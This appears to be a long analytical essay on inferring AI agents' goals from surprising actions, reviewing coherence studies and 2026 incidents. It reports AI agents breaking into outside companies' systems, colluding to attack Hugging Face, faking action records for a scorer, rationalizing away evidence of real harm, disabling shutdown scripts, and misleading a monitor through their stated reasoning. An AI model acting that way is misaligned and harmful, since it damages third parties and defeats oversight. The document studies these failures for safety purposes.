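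Suppose two agents each fill in ten order forms, ten times each, and each agent gets 20 of its 100 attempts wrong. Agent A always gets the same two forms wrong and the other eight right. Agent B gets each form wrong in two of its ten attempts at it. If a wrong attempt counts as 1 and a right one as 0, an agent that gets a form wrong with frequency p has an average squared error of p on that form, which is the sum of a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p).

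| Sum over ten forms | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 2 |
| Squared bias | 2 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0 | 1.6 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Taking the most common of several attempts would correct nearly all of B's mistakes and none of A's.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question in most experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairing real software (SWE-bench), and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions used logarithms of probabilities, but squared error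 gave similar results.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

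The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the networks trained to imitate the step-by-step procedure, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

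In a test with 320 o4-mini answers per GPQA question, averaging answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. But an agent that has sent a message or deleted a file usually cannot go back and average over several attempts. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

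### Objections to the measure

RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the paper's experiments. It adds that the paper's measure of incoherence depends only on how the error divides between bias and variance, not on how large it is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it would nearly always do what it aimed to do.

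Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would still be a much better position, because the model's rare departures from its training goal would not form a consistent plan. He maintained that the link with task length was extremely robust. He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and revised it. Another author suggested the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency".

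*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer answers to the same question would vary more because of the question, regardless of the model.

The most damaging criticism of the result about size came in October. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, fed invented answers into the original code. A model that gave the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer just as often scored 0.125. In the logarithmic version, the "average" answer is almost exactly the most common one. When that answer is right, bias disappears and every remaining mistake counts as variance. The score can therefore rise just because a model has become more accurate.

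Graham and colleagues then recalculated the results for three families of open models using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. I therefore give little weight to the claim that scale makes models less coherent.

The flaw does not explain the result about length. Models made more errors on the questions they reasoned about longest, and variance made up a larger share of those errors, so variance must also have grown in absolute terms.

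### What inconsistent answers imply about goals

Agent B has an error-incoherence of 80%, but an observer who assumes that it wants to fill in the forms correctly will correctly predict 80% of its attempts at every form. It behaves like an agent with a stable goal and a high slip rate. The high slip rate weakens what an observer can infer from a single surprising action, but it isn't evidence that the agent has no goal.

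An agent may also vary its answers for reasons other than slips. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may have several reasonable readings, or that the agent may not care which answer it gives. An agent may have a reason to vary its behaviour, too. In the two-town version of the chain-store game, for example, a rational firm with fixed payoffs fights the first competitor only one time in nine.

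More importantly, forward induction depends on consistency within a run, and error-incoherence measures consistency between runs. Imagine two versions of the buyer's agent:

| | First move | Format after declining |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Declines in half of its runs | Always its own |
| Version 2 | Declines in every run | Either format, with equal probability |

At the first move, version 1 is as inconsistent as possible and version 2 is perfectly consistent. Yet only version 1's refusal helps predict its next move, and it does so exactly. The supplier's agent would need to know how well an early choice predicts a later one in the same run. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors lists a similar property among those they had not studied, namely whether errors within a single transcript are correlated.

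### Measurements on newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference would easily excuse a contradiction. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to each model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The spread of a model's answers is the entropy

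H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions the model holds.

The average was 1.06 effective positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model. A model that departs from its usual position once in 20 answers has 1.22 effective positions on that question, so even occasional contradictions were uncommon.

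These results make it hard to argue that recent models have no stable dispositions. But the questions were short, most of the models answered with reasoning switched off, and none of them used tools. Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long sequences of reasoning and action, and a negotiating agent works through such sequences. Graham and colleagues add that their questions largely cover topics on which developers train models to answer consistently.

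### Whether preferences become more coherent

A model can give stable answers without having goals that guide its choices. The main evidence for goals comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. Examples include receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first option, and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

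P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution.

No set of utilities can fit preferences that run in a circle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a circle. Utilities also fit the preferences of more capable models better. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

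Two further results come closer to the evidence required for forward induction. Larger models valued intermediate situations by their likely outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore had some predictive power outside the format used to fit them.

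However, forcing a choice can create the appearance of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences survive small changes to the options. They took 100 statements from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of the statement to that alternative. The table shows how often a model's preference for a statement stayed the same or rose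 with each improvement.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

When the same models compared the versions directly, they ranked them correctly at least 95% of the time, so they could tell which was better. Reasoning helped every model in the table, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one.

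The test is strict because a single small dip makes a series of seven fail, even if the series rises overall, as most did. It is also lenient in that a model would pass if it chose the same option in every version. Opus 4.6's choices changed little between versions, which may explain part of its lead.

The reversals are a problem for forward induction. If an agent turns down a fallback worth 2 but would have accepted one worth 1.8, its refusal is not good evidence that it hopes for more than 2. Agents probably rank numerical payoffs more consistently than statements about religion or personal freedom, where Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals, but real negotiations involve both.

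### Agents that learn to predict each other

Stable behaviour can also emerge from repeated interaction. In March 2026, Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proved that agents who reason about each other in an endlessly repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium. The theorem requires that:

- each agent learns to predict how play will actually continue, which it will do if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has not ruled out in advance anything that really happens;
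- each agent's strategy eventually comes close to the best reply to its beliefs, at the points that play actually reaches;
- the game does not belong to a particular class in which learning and optimising can conflict.

Then, for any small number ε, play almost surely ends up staying within ε of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that agents always choose their best reply. Kang thinks language models behave more like samplers, so he also considers an agent that picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and replies to that. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best reply is at most

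1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over the probabilities of the hypotheses. If the agent gives two hypotheses 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is at most 0.02. So an agent with fixed payoffs can behave differently from run to run, and will do so less as it learns.

An agent that samples a hypothesis may sample a different one before it finishes its plan, a difficulty that the theory of forward induction doesn't have. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier's agent will give way after a refusal. In 30% of its runs, it draws that hypothesis and declines the fallback. If it keeps to its plan, it will submit its own format. But if it draws again before submitting, there is a 70% chance that it will expect the supplier's agent to insist and will submit the supplier's format. The supplier's agent has a 75% threshold for giving way, so it should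 give way to an agent that keeps to its plan and insist against one that draws again. Kang's result for samplers assumes that they carry out the plan they selected.

The theorem leaves off-path behaviour open. Evidence can't separate two hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything that happens, even if they disagree about what would follow an event that never happens. So perfect forecasts of deals that all end in the fallback don't settle what a refusal would mean.

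The theorem does not support the premise that goals persist either, because it takes the payoffs as fixed. Kang cites evidence that language models learn from context in a roughly Bayesian way. In his experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B, though, the model only chose a hypothesis from a short list, and the program around it simulated the possible replies and selected the best.

### Competent agents in unfamiliar positions

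Agent A always gets the same two forms wrong, so it looks more like an agent with a goal of its own than agent B does. But it may just misread those two forms. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) notes that language models can also appear irrational because people judge them by standards other than the ones they were trained on.

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, provides a clear case of a consistent failure without an unexpected goal. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit it. Their program won by luring KataGo into surrounding a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring and then capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. One of the researchers,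 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of such positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

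An observer who trusted KataGo's competence would look for a purpose when it left the ring undefended. She might conclude that it was making a deep sacrifice or no longer playing to win. Both conclusions would be wrong, although the goal of winning explains nearly everything else KataGo does. Watching more games wouldn't correct her, because KataGo repeats the mistake, and the resulting error would be mostly bias under the split described earlier. Testing slightly different positions would be more useful. If KataGo defends large groups of every other shape, the failure comes from the ring shape rather than from a different goal.

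KataGo's attackers steered the game into positions that normal play rarely reaches. A negotiating partner could do the same to an AI agent by making kinds of offers that were rare in its training.

### Goals that hold only in some contexts

In other cases an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to run and jump through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

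The agent passed up the coin, so forward induction sensibly implies that it was probably not after the coin. The training levels didn't reveal that the earlier theory was wrong, because "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour there. But "reach the right-hand end" may be no more general a description than "get the coin". Running to the right in these levels doesn't show what the agent would do in a level that ended on the left, where it may have no settled tendency at all.

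In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code without disclosing it made the model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They could also train a model to behave this way only when a particular cue appeared in its input. An observer who had seen that model only without the cue would have a long, consistent record of normal behaviour and could be misled about how it would act when the cue appeared.

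To test whether such a model has acquired a new character with goals of its own, Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the same kind of data. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers every time, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. When asked about unintended goals, the retrained version answered in one run that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler. But it seems to have learned an association more than an identity, because it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

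An observer who saw only one of these runs could easily infer a definite and alarming goal that another run would contradict. Part of the inconsistency may come from general damage to the model, since the model trained on insecure code also fell from 94% to 78% on a test of school mathematics. Narrow training may also contribute. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two models with a political slant, the models' answers became as consistent as those of the original model. Agents with broader training may therefore have more stable goals than these experimental models.

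Forward induction can still work when an agent's goals depend on context, because it needs those goals to persist only through the episode. Suppose the buyer's agent pushes for its own format only in deals that mention a deadline. If it declines the fallback in such a deal, its refusal predicts well which format it will submit while the deadline still applies. The refusal would be a poor predictor for the next deal if that deal had no deadline, or for the same deal if the supplier's agent lifted the deadline before the two agents chose a format.

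## What investigations of AI agents' surprising actions found

In the negotiation, the supplier's agent sees a single refusal and has to respond immediately. Developers who investigate their own agents have much more evidence. They can read what an agent wrote before it acted, and rerun it after removing a deadline or changing some other detail. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside companies during security tests, which neither developer had expected. The investigations that followed test forward induction on real off-path actions, and in several cases the first explanation was wrong.

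### How investigators test an explanation

In September 2026, Anthropic described four methods it had used on its own models, along with their limits.

The simplest method is to read the reasoning a model writes before each action. This reasoning is the most direct evidence of what the model believed and was trying to do, but it doesn't always include everything that affected the model's choice.

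Investigators can also cut off the record of a run at some point, insert a question and have the model answer it. The answers depend on the question's wording, and a model often describes its situation differently when asked "What's going on?" than when asked whether it is connected to the real internet.

In resampling, investigators edit the record of an agent's run and rerun the model many times from the point of the edit. If the agent attacked a target because it thought the target was fake, adding evidence that the target is real should make it stop. However, the edited record never matches the original situation exactly. The reruns also start partway through, so the model may just be continuing what the record shows it already doing.

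Interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools describes that activity in a paragraph of ordinary language, but the description can include made-up claims. Another gives only a score for a single word, which measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes that word.

Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both are useful only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, whereas resampling doesn't depend on the model's explanation. Other models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in the absolute percentages.

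Each of the four diagnoses of a surprise predicts something different when investigators rerun the agent:

| Diagnosis | What reruns should show |
|---|---|
| Slip | The action rarely happens again |
| Poor reasoning | The model draws another conclusion when it sees the same evidence in a different context |
| Unexpected belief | The action stops when the evidence no longer supports the belief |
| Unexpected goal | The action continues for as long as it serves that goal |

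The predictions are only rough, since an agent can have an unexpected goal and also reason badly about how to achieve it.

### Models that resisted shutdown

A dispute in 2025 concerned an experiment of this kind. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and continued with the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

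Many commentators took this as evidence that the models wanted to survive. Palisade suggested that the models might have acted this way because training on maths and programming had rewarded them for getting round obstacles.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous because they included requests to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but didn't specify which mattered more. When the two researchers added that the shutdown took priority even if it left problems unfinished, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering. If survival had been the models' main aim, this clarification should have made little difference. For these models in this test, an unexpected belief about what the user wanted explains the interference better than a survival aim does.

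In more tests published that September, Palisade found that some models still interfered when their instructions explicitly told them not to, in one case 97% of the time. Models also resisted more when the prompt mentioned that they would never run again. That would make sense if they wanted to survive, but the wording may also have suggested that the experimenter was looking for self-preservation. The tests don't show which explanation is right for the models that kept resisting.

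An observer who saw only the disabled script would probably have inferred that the model wanted to survive, and so would have expected it to resist just as hard after solving the last problem. If the model had only misread its instructions, it would have had no reason to resist once the problems were solved.

### OpenAI's agents and a check that did not exist

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a test program using one specified flaw. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to get only by breaking in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

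Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had not needed to attack anyone to get a perfect score. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they calculated.

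An observer who knew this and reasoned by forward induction would look for a belief or goal that made the attack worthwhile before concluding that the agents were irrational. The agents' written reasoning contained one. They had read the research paper about the benchmark and inferred that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. Many agents therefore believed that they had the correct flag but that the scorer would reject it.

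Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
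| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The false belief also explains other odd behavior. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they expected the scorer to search the record for its first appearance. They called agents that had already seen the flag "poisoned". They also worked hard to fake the record of their own actions, which would have been pointless if they had known that only the flag counted.

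But the belief doesn't explain why they were willing to attack another company. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, and a few expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. So anyone who expected them to put the task's limits ahead of their score was wrong about their goals as well as their beliefs.

Many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. Some thought that Hugging Face might host the scorer or the programs they were supposed to break into, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why they thought so. An observer using forward induction would have been right to look for a purpose behind the attack, but would have overestimated the agents' planning if they assumed that every step served that purpose well.

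The most direct test of this diagnosis would be telling the same agents that only the flag counts and seeing whether they submit it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do that, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence here than it often is. The agents tried to fake their actions but not their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it and so had less motive to make it misleading.

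The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators had no time to check its classification of motives closely. About 7% of the records contained actions or results that agents had faked. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

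Hugging Face could see only the intrusion. People who steal credentials and private data usually want to sell or exploit them, so a defender would reasonably have assumed the same motive here and protected whatever a thief would value most. The agents were more interested in clues about a scoring program. One of the main coordinators of their wider project also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. Whatever the intruders wanted, the right immediate response was to lock them out.

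In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents nearly always faked records for a scorer they imagined, and their attempts to escape human attention were rare and weak. If OpenAI's own engineers had seen only that agents were faking records, they could have made a different mistake and drawn the obvious inference that the agents were hiding from people.

### Agents that risked their own task

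Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. For example, some tried to take down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, they could not restore the original. Others set up scripts to send information about the scorer after they had submitted their answer, when they would no longer be running and could not use it themselves.

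These agents may have wanted to help the others. Some described their actions as altruistic, or wrote that the information could help hundreds of peers. But many also believed they were poisoned and couldn't pass anyway. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

Suppose an agent believes it has a probability c of passing, and passing is worth V to it. The experiment would give other agents a benefit B, to which it attaches a weight w. If the experiment is certain to end its own chance, it is worthwhile when

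w × B > c × V

An agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to value the benefit to others at more than half of V. If its chance of passing, c, is zero, any concern for them is enough. An observer who assumed the poisoned agents had a good chance of passing would greatly overestimate how much they cared about their peers.

The most useful comparison is with agents that thought they still had something to lose. The agent that came up with the scripts for studying the scorer had prepared a more ambitious one for its own submission, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. This suggests that its concern for others had limits, though it also expected the experiment to reveal little.

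Having nothing to lose explains why agents gave up little by making a sacrifice, but not why they made one. They may have had some concern for their peers, or they may have been following orders, since coordinators assigned them work and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One agent wrote that it should "obey" the collective. A researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but looking into this was outside the scope of the investigation.

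The records don't show how much each explanation contributed. Investigators could learn more by offering the same experiment to agents that had never seen their flag, and by varying whether an equal or a coordinator made the request. If another agent on the message board had seen only the sacrifice, it would probably have inferred strong loyalty, and might then have wrongly expected help from an agent that could still pass.

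### Anthropic's first explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real systems. Each model was trying to retrieve a flag in a fictional setting. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explained the attacks mainly as rational actions based on a false belief. The models' task was to attack things, and they had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic criticised how far one model had gone, but treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developer intends. It was also somewhat encouraged that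 the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

As forward induction recommends, Anthropic kept its assumptions that the models were competent and had the intended goals, and revised its view of what they believed. The models' written reasoning supported the revised view, since it often referred to a simulation or an exercise.

In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Using resampling and the other methods, it identified two problems, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in favour of continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). The three models had these problems to different degrees, and the original explanation held up much better for some than for others.

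### Mythos 5 and a belief that made little difference

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, its reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the model, unlike the copies, had been told there was no internet access, which was a good initial reason to expect a simulation. But that reason should have become less convincing as signs of a real system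 accumulated.

Instead, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect the real world. Anthropic interrupted the run at many points to ask it about this. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. About 15% did some 180 actions later, and almost none did by the time it published the package.

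Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. If the model had attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, the added signs should have changed its behaviour.

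So the false belief can't be the whole explanation. We could still assume the model is rational if we revise our view of its goals. Suppose it values completing the task at V, counts real harm as a loss of H, and thinks the target is real with probability p. It should continue if V is greater than p × H. In one answer, the model put p at 5% and still went ahead, which would be rational only if it considered the harm less than 20 times as bad as failing the task.

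This would also fit the model's response to an unambiguous notice. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. An agent that considers the harm somewhat worse than failing might take a chance when it is unsure whether the harm would be real, but stop when it is certain.

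But low concern for harm doesn't explain why the model seems to have adjusted its beliefs to fit its actions. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after giving the 5% figure, the model replied that the figure had been a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, without any new evidence. More generally, when the model had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

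The model also tended to continue whatever it was already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point it was testing:

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the record after three turns and still applied. A player with stable goals would have given it about the same weight as before. Anthropic calls the agent's failure to do so a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. Momentum is a problem for forward induction because an observer may conclude from many consistent actions that the agent strongly wants something, when each action has only made the next one more likely.

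Anthropic's interpretability tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about whether it was in a simulation. Its reasoning referred to a simulation for 234 actions, and for 44 of these, one tool described the model's internal activity as recognising a real system. Anthropic didn't treat this as decisive because the tool can produce made-up descriptions.

Poor reasoning and recklessness are therefore the remaining explanations for Mythos 5's actions. The false belief was probably part of the cause, but the model kept evidence from changing it and often acted the same way without it. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task.

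Training may have encouraged the habit. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, and biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. But Anthropic also trained a version of the model on more tasks that reward accepting a legitimate obstacle. That version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

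An outside agent would have seen none of this. At one stage, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency because it wanted money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address so that it could publish the package. Once it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, it no longer needed the money. An observer who had taken it for a thief and inferred greed from the search would have expected it to keep looking for money.

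### An internal model that stopped once

The second incident involved an unreleased Anthropic research model with abilities similar to Mythos 5's. Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the run, and while looking for it, the model reached the public internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system, which it took to be part of the exercise, but withdrew when it recognised the name of a real company.

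Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, letting it take up to ten more actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. Yet in July, Anthropic had treated the model's original decision to back off as a sign that newer models might behave better.

This doesn't show that it would have continued indefinitely. If each further block of ten actions had given it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same cause had kept it going in every block, that chance could have stayed near 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

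Unlike Mythos 5, the model responded to what it believed about its target. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, but always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. It also abandoned the task in every rerun where Anthropic offered it a way to quit without penalty when its original target disappeared.

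The model's false belief that it was in a simulation therefore remains the main reason for the attack, although it reached that belief through bad reasoning. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of a real system, but the model itself had labelled only 31% that way in its reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the whole period of deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of cases that it was in a simulation, so the mistake was typical of the model in that situation and the withdrawal was unusual.

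The company's security staff would have seen an intruder break in and then leave, and might have concluded that it had found what it wanted or feared detection. Even if they had guessed the true reason, they would have been wrong to rely on the model to stop next time. Its withdrawal looked deliberate and the reasoning behind it was sensible, but they couldn't have learned from one run how rarely the model would make that choice.

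### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag on the intended target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs. When Anthropic questioned it, the model acknowledged in 89% of its answers that the company was a real business, but in 75% it also said it had permission to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers.

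Anthropic tested both beliefs by editing the record:

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model accessed the company's system | Reruns in which it went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration details of a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

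More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, because the model already believed it, but evidence about permission had a large effect. An unexpected belief therefore still explains the model's action, but that belief was about authorisation rather than whether the company was real.

The belief was also careless. Opus 4.7 had the information it needed to conclude that it lacked permission, but it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had none.

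The company saw an intruder download users' data and delete an account. It would naturally have inferred that the intruder didn't care about permission, and so wouldn't have expected a banner to help. That inference would have been reasonable for a human attacker, but this intruder was an AI agent, and a banner would have prevented most of the harm. The company would have overlooked a simple defence.

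Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that the task was impossible. It tried to quit, but the command failed, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into another organisation's system, which it seems to have believed was part of the exercise. An observer who saw only the intrusion would have inferred that the agent was determined to succeed, even though it had been trying to quit.

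Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others, so the conclusion that the model held a false belief is provisional. The model almost never considered that it might be attacking an outsider and never questioned its authority to attack, so it may have been reckless as well as mistaken.

### When the stated reasons mislead

Anthropic indirectly tested whether access to an agent's reasoning always helps an observer, as these cases might suggest. It gave the records to a monitor, another AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour.

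When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and classified the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In its July account, Anthropic had made the same mistake of accepting the model's explanation.

The monitor would have caught the incident involving the internal research model only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The model's actions and their results didn't raise an alarm, possibly because they looked like an ordinary security exercise.

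An observer could therefore examine an agent's actions before reading its stated reasons for them. If the actions and the reasons lead to different conclusions, she can look for a test that distinguishes between those conclusions, as Anthropic did with its edited records. A stated belief deserves more weight if changing the evidence for it also changes what the agent does.

### Later findings

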